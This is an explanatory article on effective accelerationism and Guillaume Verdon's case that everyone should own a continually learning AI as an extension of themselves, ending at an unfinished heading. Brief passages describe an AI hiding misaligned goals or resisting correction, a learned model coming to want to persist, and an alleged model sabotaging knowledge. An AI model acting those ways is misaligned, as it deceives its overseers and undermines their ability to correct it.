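# Effective accelerationism and personal AI as an extension of the mind

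## What is effective accelerationism, and what does owning an AI model mean?

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a loose movement of engineers, investors and pseudonymous internet writers who want technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible. It began on Twitter (now X) in 2022. Its best-known founder, the Canadian physicist Guillaume Verdon, also argues that everyone should own an AI model that learns from them and works as an extension of themselves. A person could accept either idea without the other. For example, many people want AI to advance quickly but do not care who owns it.

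### How it began

Verdon was working on secret projects at Google when he opened an anonymous Twitter account during pandemic isolation. In a 2026 interview with the documentary-maker John Greer for the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he said he chose the name Beff Jezos so that anyone guessing at the owner would think of Amazon. He felt that restrictions on what he could say had begun to limit what he could think, and he wanted strangers to judge his ideas without knowing his job.

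The account drew him into Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms that anybody can join, where he met another pseudonymous user, bayeslord. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon said that on those evenings the group talked about the meaning of life, started "ripping on EAs and AI safety", and bonded over it. EAs are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of them consider the dangers of AI among the world's most important problems. The "effective" in "effective accelerationism" is a jab at them, and "accelerationism" comes from an older school of thought that most people associate with the British philosopher Nick Land.

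Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022 with a tweet and a newsletter post that four pseudonymous authors had put together from notes on one of their long Twitter Spaces. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay in The New Atlantis on the movement's rise, he later admitted it was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published on 10 July, was a more serious attempt to give the joke a foundation. Verdon, who writes as Jezos, was about to start a hardware company, Extropic, and wrote it during what he expected to be his last two weeks of holiday for a decade.

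Most of the *Notes* is an argument from physics: life, intelligence and capitalism are all ways for matter to capture energy and put it to use, and a society adapts best when many competitors try many things and no central authority chooses among them. The practical advice is to let markets find out what a new technology is good for. Another post, which the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, read aloud to Verdon in December 2023, lists four goals:

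- harness more energy, and so climb the Kardashev scale, a ranking of civilisations by the power they use;
- increase human flourishing through growth in population and the economy;
- create artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can;
- carry humanity beyond the Earth.

The label spread quickly among people with money and followers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, both adopted it. In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed the Beff Jezos account among the patron saints of techno-optimism. Many of the newcomers did not work on AI. The New Atlantis attributes their enthusiasm to years of public hostility towards the technology industry, which had left people who build things wanting encouragement to continue. Turing Church's *Effective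 accelerationism (e/acc) is good* supports e/acc for reasons that extend well beyond AI, to biotechnology, mind uploading and the settlement of space.

In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Verdon, which few people had known (Fortune, 2023). The Forbes journalists compared recordings of Verdon's public talks with Jezos's voice in the Twitter Spaces, and a forensic audio laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver confirmed the match. Verdon told Fridman that the journalists had also gone through company filings and his private Facebook account, and had approached his investors. He said he then felt cornered and confirmed his identity. Forbes defended the story as a matter of public interest. Verdon's account had just passed 50,000 followers, but he thought that was a poor reason to unmask anyone and called the practice a way of suppressing speech.

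Whether or not it was ethical to identify him, doing so revealed that he has a financial interest in the wide spread of AI he argues for. His company, Extropic, designs chips meant to make AI use far less energy, so that, as he told Fridman, computing "can be everywhere". He is open about this interest, and told Greer that he was "obviously" biased about his own line of hardware.

### Doomers and decels

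Writers in the movement call their opponents "doomers" or "decels". A doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is a broader term for anyone who holds technology back, whatever the reason, including regulators, timid managers and environmentalists who want the economy to shrink. Both words are insults, and few people call themselves either one except as a joke.

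Doomers fear, roughly, that an AI model might have the wrong goals and its makers might be unable to correct them. Developers train a model and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its goals line by line. If a weak system comes out of training with aims slightly different from the intended ones, its makers notice and fix it. A system much more capable than its makers might hide the difference or resist the repair, and they might not get a second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has worked on this problem since the 2000s, for most of that time with a small audience.

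That changed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, so the people issuing warnings now included people building the technology. This looked suspicious to e/acc's writers, because a company may ask for strict rules out of fear or because the rules would keep out smaller rivals.

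Neither founder dismisses safety work itself. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord as saying that "reliability engineering is valuable work", and Verdon told Fridman that he would argue for AI safety if nobody were working on it. But Verdon objects that safety is a perfect cover for centralising power, because people can always demand more of it. When Hsu suggested that doomers would probably welcome any amount of experiment so long as the chance of catastrophe stayed very low, Verdon replied that this is impossible, because preventing the extreme outcomes would prevent the great inventions as well as the disasters. Much of the disagreement depends on whether he is right, and in the interview he supported this claim mainly with analogies from evolution and finance.

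### Where the movement stands in late 2026

In 2026, Verdon said to Greer, "We won, right?" and added, "At least for now." He meant that e/acc had shifted opinion enough to stop governments from regulating AI heavily. Regulation has indeed stayed fairly light, but e/acc's role in that is harder to check, because companies and investors with a great deal of money at stake wanted light regulation anyway. Verdon also allowed that the trend might be reversing. Several prominent technology investors had welcomed Donald Trump's election in 2024 because they hoped for looser rules, and 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* is a scathing account of what they got.

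On 18 November 2026, Verdon signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, which had also published the 2023 warning about extinction. *The MisAnthropic Statement* attacks Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, just before the company's stock-market debut. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power while racing to build it first. They include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Not a safe AI company* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the organiser, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

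The signatories all dislike one company gathering so much power, but they still disagree about how fast AI should be developed. Months earlier, Verdon had told Hsu that Anthropic was obsessed with building a singleton, a single AI with effective control over everyone else. Accelerationists can object to a singleton because it would end competition, and doomers can object because they doubt that anyone could control it.

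### A movement without members

"There's no formal org whatsoever," Verdon told Fridman. E/acc has no formal membership, so nobody can be expelled, and its founders encourage people who disagree to start a variant. They call this a fork, the programmers' word for a copy of a project that is developed separately. The best-known fork is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation ahead of others.

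Even the founding texts are not uniform. The *Notes* say that "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" are post-humanists, people who expect intelligence to leave the human body behind, which implies that other parts are not. Verdon's own views have also changed. He told Greer that he once favoured pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance with central authority is necessary, though he would still have no AI regulation for now. He also described Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character", whose opinions he pushed to the opposite extreme from the prevailing ones because Twitter rewarded extremes. Tweets from that account are therefore weak evidence of what even Verdon believes. His long interviews are better evidence, and a claim about what "e/acc thinks" is of little use unless it names who holds the view.

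The claim about personal AI, for example, comes from Verdon, who told Greer he wished everyone had an AI "that's online learning, and that they own and control". To see how much he is asking for, readers need to know what a model is and what parts of it a person can own.

### What a model is made of

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is a very large calculation. It takes in text and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Models of the same design differ in their weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) by which the calculation multiplies its inputs. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model and alter it.

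Training is the process that sets these numbers. They start out random. The computer takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, hides the next word, and scores the model by the probability *p* it gave to the word that really came next. The usual score is −ln *p*, which developers call the loss. If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; at 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at certainty it is zero. The computer then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the helpful direction:

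new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

After a vast number of such steps, the model predicts text well, which requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning. Developers then train it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as helpful answers and polite refusals. This further training is called fine-tuning, and anyone who has the weights can do more of it.

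Inference means running the model after training. The weights stay fixed, however long the conversation lasts. When a chatbot remembers its user's name from last week, it is usually because the software around it has saved a note and added it to the model's input, without changing the weights. Verdon made the same point to Hsu with a comparison to *Memento*, a film about a man who cannot form new memories and relies on notes. He wants online learning, which would keep adjusting the weights as new experience arrives.

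Most people use AI models through a company's service. They send text to the company's computers and receive an answer, while the weights stay on those computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, although the licence may restrict how the model is used and the developer may keep the training text private.

### Four degrees of control

"Owning an AI" can therefore mean several things, and the differences come down to who holds the file and the machine.

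| Arrangement | Whose machine runs it | Who can change the weights | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented assistant | The company's | The company | The company |
| Open weights on a rented machine | A cloud provider's | The user, by fine-tuning | The provider, but the user can take the file elsewhere |
| Open weights at home | The user's | The user, by fine-tuning | Nobody at a distance |
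| Owned model that keeps learning | The user's | The user, and daily use itself | Nobody at a distance |

Suppose Marta plans her family's dinners with an AI. Her son cannot eat gluten, and she likes to cure her own bacon with a small amount of sodium nitrite, a salt that is poisonous in larger doses.

She can tell a rented assistant about the gluten, and a memory feature may carry the fact into later conversations. She can also ask for shorter recipes. If the assistant won't discuss nitrite, she can try rephrasing the question, but the company set that restriction in training and in standing instructions she may never see. The company may also replace the model with one that plans meals she likes less, and she can only complain or cancel. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but they generally keep the altered weights.

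If she rents a computer from a cloud provider and runs an open-weight model on it, she writes the standing instructions. She can fine-tune the model on three hundred family recipes until it suggests her grandmother's dumplings unprompted, and keep that version for as long as she likes. The provider can still raise its price or close her account, and unless she takes special precautions, its staff could in principle read the data she processes on the machine. But she can keep a copy of the model file and move to a competitor.

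If she runs the same file at home, which is called local inference, she can plan dinner without an internet connection, and her son's medical details stay in the house. Her hardware limits how large a model she can run. The developer still has some influence, because it chose the original training text, which shaped the weights throughout. Fine-tuning can change how the model tends to respond, but no household could repeat the training from the start. The model also doesn't change between rounds of fine-tuning. If she says on Monday that the fish was too salty and nothing saves a note of it, the model won't have that information in Tuesday's conversation.

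In a model that keeps learning, Monday's complaint changes the weights. By spring the model might plan around swimming lessons and the cheap fish on Fridays, though nobody wrote either down. Marta can pause the learning or go back to a copy she saved in January. She cannot easily read what the model has learned about her family, or remove one thing she wishes it hadn't learned, because each thing is spread across many weights that also affect other behavior. A file of notes is a cruder way to remember a family, but she can read it and delete a line. She decides who may change the model, yet she may find it harder than before to say how it has changed.

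## What do its writers say about personal AI?

Verdon gave his fullest statement of the claim about an hour and a half into the interview for Hsu's podcast, while answering a question about something else. Greer had asked whether he would want China to stop too if the United States paused work on the most capable models. Verdon said that the two countries would carry on in secret, objected to people comparing AI with nuclear weapons, and moved on to the American constitution. Then he said that in future everyone should "own their own computer, own their own AI". This AI should adapt to its owner, keep learning, and be "an extension of themselves". The alternative was "Borg-like minds", by which he meant centralised AIs under the control of a committee. (The Borg, in *Star Trek*, absorb individuals into one collective mind.)

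Greer didn't press Verdon on any of this and next asked about his favourite film. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, the episode's notes page, divides the conversation into nine chapters, none of them about personal AI. Verdon didn't lay out an argument for the claim step by step, but most of the steps appear elsewhere in the same interview or in earlier ones.

### What he is asking for

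Owning a computer and owning an AI are separate demands, since Marta could keep her own model file on a rented machine. Verdon has worried about hardware for years. In the March 2023 conversation transcribed on diyhpl.us, he described a "very dark future" in which Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, sells them only to organisations that a "priesthood" has approved.

He did not tell Greer why the AI has to keep learning. One likely reason is that if the AI keeps learning from Marta's life, the developer's influence on its weights should shrink, though it may never disappear.

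This part of the wish conflicts with something Verdon told Hsu earlier in the interview. He said that doomers wrongly imagine machines as greedy, suspicious humans. He thinks today's AIs have almost no interest in their own survival because they are "stateless" and keep nothing but notes between one job and the next. If that changed, he conceded, they might come to want to persist. A model that learned from its owner for ten years would no longer be stateless, so his reassurance about today's models doesn't cover the ones he would like everyone to own. He added that people who wanted to destroy such machines would be the ones provoking a conflict, and that he hopes to align the interests of people and machines in both directions. That hope depends on how people and machines will behave, so it is much less reassuring than a machine having no interest in its own survival.

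Verdon came closest to defining "extension" when he spoke to Fridman in December 2023. He said that people already augment themselves with phones and would soon wear devices that see what they see, such as the Humane AI Pin, a badge with a camera and a built-in assistant. If a person and a device share experience and context, communicate, and have some channel for input and output, he said, "really it's an extension of yourself".

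That test is loose enough that a spouse would arguably pass it. It also doesn't require ownership, so a rented assistant with a camera and a good memory would qualify as easily as a model in Marta's own house. His own example shows why he might later have wanted to add ownership. Humane sold most of its business in February 2025 and shut down the service behind the Pin, which lost most of its functions within days. Anyone who had come to treat the Pin as part of themselves lost it because of a company's decision.

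Verdon sometimes talks about copies of people as well as extensions. He told Hsu's interviewers that he would upload himself, that his tweets would probably be enough to train a model of Beff Jezos, and that a few bots already imitate the character. Such a model could go on tweeting without him, whereas an extension, as he uses the word, is supposed to make a living person more capable.

### The argument, step by step

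Put in order, his case for personal AI runs roughly like this:

1. People are already part machine, and AI will make them more so.
2. Whoever trains a model can steer the beliefs of the people who rely on it.
3. A side with much better AI can predict the weaker side, and so dominate it.
4. Any single centre of AI power will attract people who want to misuse it.
5. So AI capability should spread as widely as possible, and the law should protect private ownership of it.

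When Hsu asked about people who want humans to stay in charge as they are, Verdon said that people are "already hybrids" with their phones and smartwatches, and that staying the same is a way of dying out slowly. He said people can change their genes, perhaps with AI's help, or merge with machines through wearable devices and implants, and he expects somebody to try each of these paths. He acknowledged to Fridman that handing work to machines means "letting go of a bit of agency" in return for much more leverage over the world, and that humanity "may dilute" itself along the way.

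If he is right, a person can't really choose whether to depend on AI, only on what terms. This is plausible for some kinds of dependence, such as navigation, since many people can no longer find their way across town without a phone. It is less plausible for others, such as relying on a model for one's opinions.

The second step is about opinions. Verdon told Fridman that people will come to treat language models as their source of truth, much as many already treat social media. A company with a monopoly could then shape its users' culture by choosing its models' "cultural priors", or starting assumptions. He thought Elon Musk had founded the AI company xAI partly to prevent this. In the nightmare he described to Hsu, a world government held the monopoly. It would use its single AI to work out how the public thinks and what to tell people so that they consented to anything. In effect, the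 AI would prompt people as people now prompt chatbots, and elections would continue but mean nothing.

In his interview with Greer, Verdon cited what he considered a real case. He alleged that Anthropic's Fable model was "literally sabotaging" knowledge about machine learning, the techniques used to build AI, in order to protect the company. He gave no details. The general worry does not depend on whether he is right, because every developer makes choices in training that users rarely see. Verdon offered no measurements in these interviews of how far those choices change people's beliefs.

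Owning the model helps with this only up to a point. Marta inherits the original developer's choices with the file, but nobody will suddenly change it, and she can take her time comparing it with other models. If she rents an assistant and the company quietly alters it, she may notice only that it recommends a particular brand of stock cube unusually often.

Verdon considers gaps in AI capability the greatest danger. In his conversation with Fridman, he defines intelligence as the ability to perceive, predict and control the world. So if one company or country has much better AI than another, it can model its rival and control it. Suppose Marta's supermarket has an AI that predicts the highest price she will pay for gluten-free flour. Without help, she will probably pay it. An assistant that checks six other shops in a second would put her in a stronger position, as long as it is nearly as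 good as the supermarket's AI. Verdon wants what he calls a near equilibrium of capabilities, in which openly available models trail the leading companies' models only slightly.

He gives a separate reason for distrusting any single centre of power, even a well-meaning one. He told Hsu that he thinks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a good person, but that someone less honest could take over the company, and that the more powerful its AI becomes, the more such people will try. He made the same point to Fridman using quantum computing, his old field, where engineers protect fragile quantum information by spreading it over many components, so that damage to a few of them doesn't destroy it. His example of the opposite was OpenAI, where in November 2023 a handful of board members dismissed the chief executive and came close to breaking up the company.

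All this makes a fair case against putting one company or government in charge of AI. It makes a weaker case for giving every person their own model, because competition between companies might be enough to keep control from being concentrated. Verdon sometimes seems to agree. Discussing Anthropic's recent trouble with the Trump administration over its most capable model, Mythos, he told Hsu that they wouldn't be having that conversation if OpenAI and xAI had models of the same class. He also urged people worried about the future to contribute to open source or join "alternative labs", neither of which requires Marta to own a model.

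Steering and domination call for different remedies. Suppose Marta rents her assistant each month from whichever of five competing companies has the best one. She is about as well equipped as anybody, so the supermarket can't easily outwit her, but each company decides what advice its model gives her. If she runs a small model at home instead, nobody can tamper with its advice, but the supermarket's much larger model can still predict her better than hers can predict the supermarket. To be safe from both dangers, she would have to own a model close to the best available, which is a much greater demand than owning just any model.

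### When ownership came in

The *Notes* that Beff and bayeslord published in July 2022 say nothing about owning a personal AI. The two already distrusted central control and worried that a hierarchy fails when someone corrupts the people at the top. But they were defending competition among companies, states and other large groups, and said little about what an individual should have. If anything, they were looking beyond the individual and humanity itself, and dismissed the idea that improving humans is the only moral way forward as "awfully anthropocentric". The four goals that Fridman read aloud from another early post include creating AGI, but none concerns who should own it.

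This isn't very surprising, as ChatGPT did not yet exist. Few people wondered who should own an AI assistant because hardly anyone had one.

By March 2023 effective accelerationists were discussing personal AI, partly because of a leak. On the day of the conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed, the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with selected researchers, were circulating on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Verdon was delighted, and predicted that companies such as OpenAI would follow the same course as Netflix, which was at first so cheap and convenient that people had little reason to pirate films. The companies would sell access below cost to attract everybody, then raise prices or let quality slip. Users would slowly leave to run their own models, which "might not be as massive" but would at least be free. He said that he and his allies had a responsibility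 to spread "ownership of compute", meaning the hardware that AI runs on.

This forecast has not come true so far, although Verdon gave no date for it. Most people still use AI through a company's service. The first owners he mentioned were companies, which he expected to bring models in-house, train them on private data and run them on their own machines. He mentioned individual users later in the conversation, as dissatisfied customers, and did not yet describe their models as part of them.

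Nine months later, he did talk to Fridman about extensions of the self, but in a different part of the conversation from his remarks on power. In those remarks, he wanted everyone, including hackers, graduate students and "every kid in their mom's basement", to have "access" to models and a chance to contribute to research. He thought this would prevent a "neural tyranny", in which a few people control the world's AI. In his view, excluding people slows everyone down because it leaves fewer people looking for better ways to build AI. He objected to an executive order from President Biden because he feared it would lead to people having to register their graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, with the government. He wanted people to be able to "own a piece of the future", a vaguer goal than owning a model.

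His own history probably influenced this. After leaving Google, he had moved back in with his parents, sold his car and bought about $100,000 worth of GPUs. Someone in that position needs to be free to own hardware in order to start a company. Marta wants a computer of her own for quite different reasons, and the Fridman interview is much more useful to a founder than to a cook like her.

The comparison with gun rights was public by December 2024, when Verdon discussed it with the libertarian magazine Reason. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* has the question of a "Second Amendment for AI" in its headline, but the chapter on it lasts less than three minutes in a conversation of well over an hour. The magazine also says that part of Extropic's purpose is to keep AGI out of the control of any single company or government.

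Personal ownership was a later addition, at least to the *Notes*. Someone could accept everything in the *Notes* and still be content to rent rather than own. The owned computer, the model that keeps learning and the extended self first appeared together in one sentence in 2026, about four years after the movement began.

### An assistant for everyone

Marc Andreessen seems content for other people to use personal AI that they don't own. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he wrote that every child will have an AI tutor with endless patience and knowledge, and every adult will have an assistant that also serves as coach, mentor and therapist and stays with them throughout life. This is nearly as intimate as Verdon's vision. But Andreessen was interested in what the assistant would do for people, which it could do from a company's servers, and he didn't ask that they own it.

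Andreessen wanted open-source AI to spread freely, alongside whatever large companies and start-ups chose to build. He expected AI to become the layer through which people control nearly everything else, and he feared that governments and activists would pressure companies into deciding what it may say. This fear is close to Verdon's worry about steering. His remedy, Andreessen wrote, was to keep the market open and stop big companies from using regulation to shut out their competitors. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" says that machines augment human intelligence and so raise productivity and wages, but this argument does not address who owns the machines.

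Andreessen's firm invests in companies that sell access to AI. That doesn't make him wrong, but it may help explain why he found a rented assistant good enough. Verdon designs chips, so he has a similar reason to prefer a future in which everyone needs chips.

In a March 2023 conversation with Verdon, Andreessen said that if large companies kept locking down their models, "renegade kids" would spend the next hundred years trying to unlock them. Even if they succeeded, the AI would still belong to someone else.

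Two other speakers that evening more directly addressed who should hold the weights. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, argued that AI is decentralised by nature, because anyone can pass the weights on as a file and no authority can recall them. He complained that nobody outside the companies could yet tinker with a model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released nearly three years earlier. He was right that a file is easy to copy, but running the model also requires hardware, which can't be copied in the same way.

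Bayeslord argued for spreading powerful models early on security grounds, and called his argument "alpha dissipation". Alpha is an investor's word for an advantage over the rest of the market. If companies keep the most powerful models to themselves while everyone else has weak tools, he argued, anyone who manages to build a powerful one for "nefarious purposes" gains an enormous advantage. If models spread early, everybody's defences improve together and the advantage shrinks. In the same conversation he admitted, as Verdon did not, that AI might become more centralised regardless of what people wanted. He expected this to happen over the following years if better models kept requiring much more computing power.

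According to the transcript on diyhpl.us, neither of them said that a person's AI should be part of that person. They wanted the weights released so that companies, hobbyists and security engineers could use them. The idea that everyone should own an AI as an extension of themselves is therefore best treated as Verdon's view, which others in e/acc may or may not share. Buterin, who has his own ideas about which technologies to speed up, debated Verdon on concentrated power and open source in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast episode from Andreessen's firm, a16z.

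### Free speech for machines, and a right to compute

Just before his remark about personal AI, Verdon demanded two legal protections. He wants the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which prevents the government from restricting speech, to cover "synthetic speech", the words AI models produce. He also wants AI compute to have an equivalent of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms.

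He had argued for free machine speech before, but for another reason. In 2023 he told Fridman that free speech would give language models freedom of thought, just as it does for people. He said the models would eventually have good ideas about how to run society, and that people ought to hear them. By 2026 he was defending free synthetic speech for the sake of humans. He argued that it would prevent any central authority from prescribing what people can think.

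Fridman had objected that one person could flood public debate with convincing bots, and Verdon agreed that this was a problem. He suggested that platforms find some way to certify that an account belongs to a human, who could still use a pseudonym, and that they clearly label bots. This is sensible, but it means that he does not want to treat machine speech quite like human speech. A government that required such labels might also come into conflict with the right he proposes.

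The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it would not stop a developer from training a model to be evasive about nitrite or machine learning. If the danger is a committee inside a company, a right to synthetic speech could even protect that committee, because the company might invoke the right to defend its choices against a regulator who wanted them changed.

Verdon fears that a government might ban GPUs for ordinary people, keep them for itself and a few favoured organisations, and use the advantage to gain still more power. Private ownership would make this harder. He told Hsu's interviewers that not everyone needs a supercomputer in the basement, but that there should be "a smaller gap" between what individuals have and what the most powerful organisations have. He did not say how small, which matters because a gap that leaves someone able to plan dinner with their own AI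 might still leave them helpless against anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

He had rejected a comparison with nuclear weapons moments before he compared AI to guns. Nuclear weapons are purely destructive, he said, whereas intelligence mostly creates order, and he argued that the answer to somebody's harmful AI is a better AI on the other side. He can hold both positions if he thinks AI is like a rifle, useful to its owner but not powerful enough to destroy a city. But people who want strict controls on the most capable models think those models may become far more dangerous than a rifle, so the gun comparison will persuade only those who already agree with him about how dangerous AI is.

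A right to compute would do less than Verdon hopes, because he wants everyone to have a powerful machine. It would let Marta keep one if she could afford it, just as the Second Amendment lets Americans own guns without giving anyone a gun. Verdon is relying on cheaper hardware, including Extropic's, to make the machines affordable for everyone.

Ownership also brings liability, which he has only partly acknowledged. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that this would lead customers to prefer safe and reliable products. The obvious one to sue is the company when it runs the model, but under his rule Marta would be liable for a model she runs herself, even if her neighbour borrowed the kitchen assistant and it recommended ten times the safe amount of nitrite. He did not explain in either interview how ordinary households would bear that risk,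 or whether they would all need insurance.

### Montana's law

Montana already has a law along these lines, the Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025. The act allows the state to restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is close to strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to laws that limit fundamental rights. The act covers software and algorithms as well as hardware. It also requires anyone who puts an AI system in control of critical infrastructure to have a policy for managing the risks, so its drafters did not regard all AI regulation as an attack on liberty.

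The Montana law explicitly protects private ownership, which is what Verdon wants, but it binds only government within the state, and a federal ban on GPUs would override it. A company could still withdraw the assistant Marta rents, and she would still have to pay for her own machine.

Verdon was talking about a Second Amendment for AI only four months before Gianforte signed the law, but the timing is weak evidence that e/acc influenced it. The bill's sponsor, the Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had worked on digital privacy for years, and the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, supported the bill. Both had their own reasons to favour property rights and limited government. Verdon did not mention Montana when he called for protection of compute in his interview with Hsu the following year. E/acc may still have had some influence, but his interviews with Fridman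 and Hsu contain no claim that the movement had a part in the law.

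## Where did these ideas come from?

On Hsu's podcast, Verdon called himself "Landian", after the British philosopher Nick Land, because he believes that capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm. He named nobody as a source for his idea of personal AI. Accelerationism and the idea of personal AI are both much older than e/acc. Accelerationism grew out of French philosophy and a short-lived research group at an English university in the 1990s. The hope that a computer could become part of how a person thinks goes back to American researchers of around 1960, who worked largely with military funding.

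Similar ideas are weak evidence of influence here, because people who like both markets and computers often reach the same conclusions without having read each other. The evidence is stronger when Verdon or his collaborators name a predecessor, which they do for only a few of the people below.

### Capitalism as a runaway process

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari described capitalism as a force that breaks up old ties of family, place and custom, a process they called deterritorialisation. They thought that capitalism also puts up new boundaries, and they wondered whether a revolutionary should push the process further instead of resisting it. Accelerationists have quoted this passage ever since, especially the phrase "accelerate the process", which it borrows from Nietzsche.

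In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land explained the idea through feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. When the room gets too warm, it turns the heating off and the temperature falls. Positive feedback amplifies a change instead, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks capitalism works like the microphone. Trade pays for machines, the machines make more goods to trade, and each round is bigger than the last. He wrote that this process has no purpose except its own growth, and that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master".

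Land developed this idea while lecturing in philosophy at the University of Warwick. According to Lê's *The no-human future* (2026), he at first opposed capitalism and, around 1988, hoped for an insurrection. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism's machines would do more than any rebels to end humans' belief that they are the centre of the universe. In 1995 he and the philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), whose work mixed philosophy with science fiction and the occult, and involved a lot of amphetamine use. Land later had a breakdown, moved to Shanghai and became a leading writer of the neo-reactionary right, which wants to replace democracy.

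The critic Benjamin Noys named these ideas accelerationism in 2010, and he meant it as a criticism. According to e-flux's summary of his definition, the term covered thinkers who wanted to break through the limits of capitalism by turning capitalism against itself.

Land calls capitalism an intelligence, and he means it fairly literally. Firms try things, those that guess wrong go bankrupt, and the survivors' methods spread, so the system as a whole discovers things that nobody in it set out to find. At first it does this with human brains. As machines get cheaper and smarter, competition favours the firms that replace people with them, until the system no longer needs people at all. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* recalls that Land called this an "invasion from the future" in 1993.

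The early steps are reasonable, because markets do reveal information, but the last is much weaker. Runaway processes usually stop when they run out of something they need, as a fire does when it has burned all the wood. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* (Tuomas, 2022) criticised Land for assuming that capitalism is heading for a technological singularity, when the climate crisis might stop the process first.

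### What Verdon kept and what he dropped

Land's influence on e/acc is easy to document. In a footnote to the *Notes*, Beff and bayeslord credited him with the view of capitalism as a form of intelligence. They also hoped to hasten the "technocapital singularity", a phrase in Land's vocabulary. In *Merchants of Death*, Breland traced e/acc back to Land but found that its proponents kept their distance from him. Verdon evidently doesn't mind the association now, at least on this point.

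Land wrote in the 1990s that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and *Science and Culture* quotes Lê describing this vision as joyous for Land. Verdon has dropped Land's pleasure in this outcome and tells people to accelerate so that they will survive. He told Hsu that people who build useful technology earn money and status, which makes their ideas and genes more likely to survive, while a doomer who retreats to a bunker drops out of both the gene pool and the culture. He wants a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither people nor machines live as parasites on the other. Andreessen is even more optimistic. *The no-human future* quotes him saying that the techno-capital machine "works for us", which is almost the reverse of what Land wrote.

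Verdon has also dropped Land's contempt for democracy. He wants private ownership of AI compute partly because he thinks a monopoly would destroy democracy.

Some of Land's indifference to human survival still remains. Verdon expects that some future machines will have no connection to humans, and told Hsu that he was "at peace with all these paths". Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concluded that anyone who takes AGI seriously must read e/acc as a plan to speed up the replacement and extinction of humanity. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post critical of e/acc, called this kind of charge a smear. The commenter replied that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness in it would be worth less, and that e/acc trusts markets to keep AI aligned with people.

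The argument depends heavily on trust in markets. Markets reward an AI for serving whoever can pay, so they protect people only as long as people can pay. Land expected the same markets to discard humans.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

Verdon also took the word "hyperstition" from Land's circle. It means a belief or fiction that helps to make itself true. Unlike a superstition, it comes true because people act on it. In a bank run, for example, depositors hear a rumour that the bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. The CCRU went much further and wrote about fictions that travel back in time to cause themselves, partly in earnest and partly as horror writing.

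Verdon leaves out the time travel. He told Hsu that a brain both predicts the world and steers it towards its predictions, an idea he credits to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and compared this to a car going where the driver's eyes look. On his account, people obsessed with AI doom therefore make it more likely. He thinks this has already happened once, when doomers described human-level AI so vividly that the heads of AI laboratories saw a very profitable product in it, then used the doomers' ideas to recruit clever staff. Greer mentioned that doomers he had met regretted their part in it, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given Yudkowsky some of the credit.

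This is plausible as history, but it doesn't support Verdon's advice to stop thinking about doom. Engineers think about collapse when they design bridges, and bridges rarely collapse. Whether fearing something makes it more likely depends on how people respond to the fear, and Verdon has little evidence beyond anecdotes that fearing doom makes it more likely.

He believes in hopeful hyperstition too, and says that his company would not exist if he had not been a "slightly insane optimist". He may be right, but we hear less from optimistic founders whose companies went bankrupt. His remark that everyone will own an AI could be an attempt at hyperstition, so it is safer to read it as a wish than as a forecast.

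### Left accelerationists and extropians

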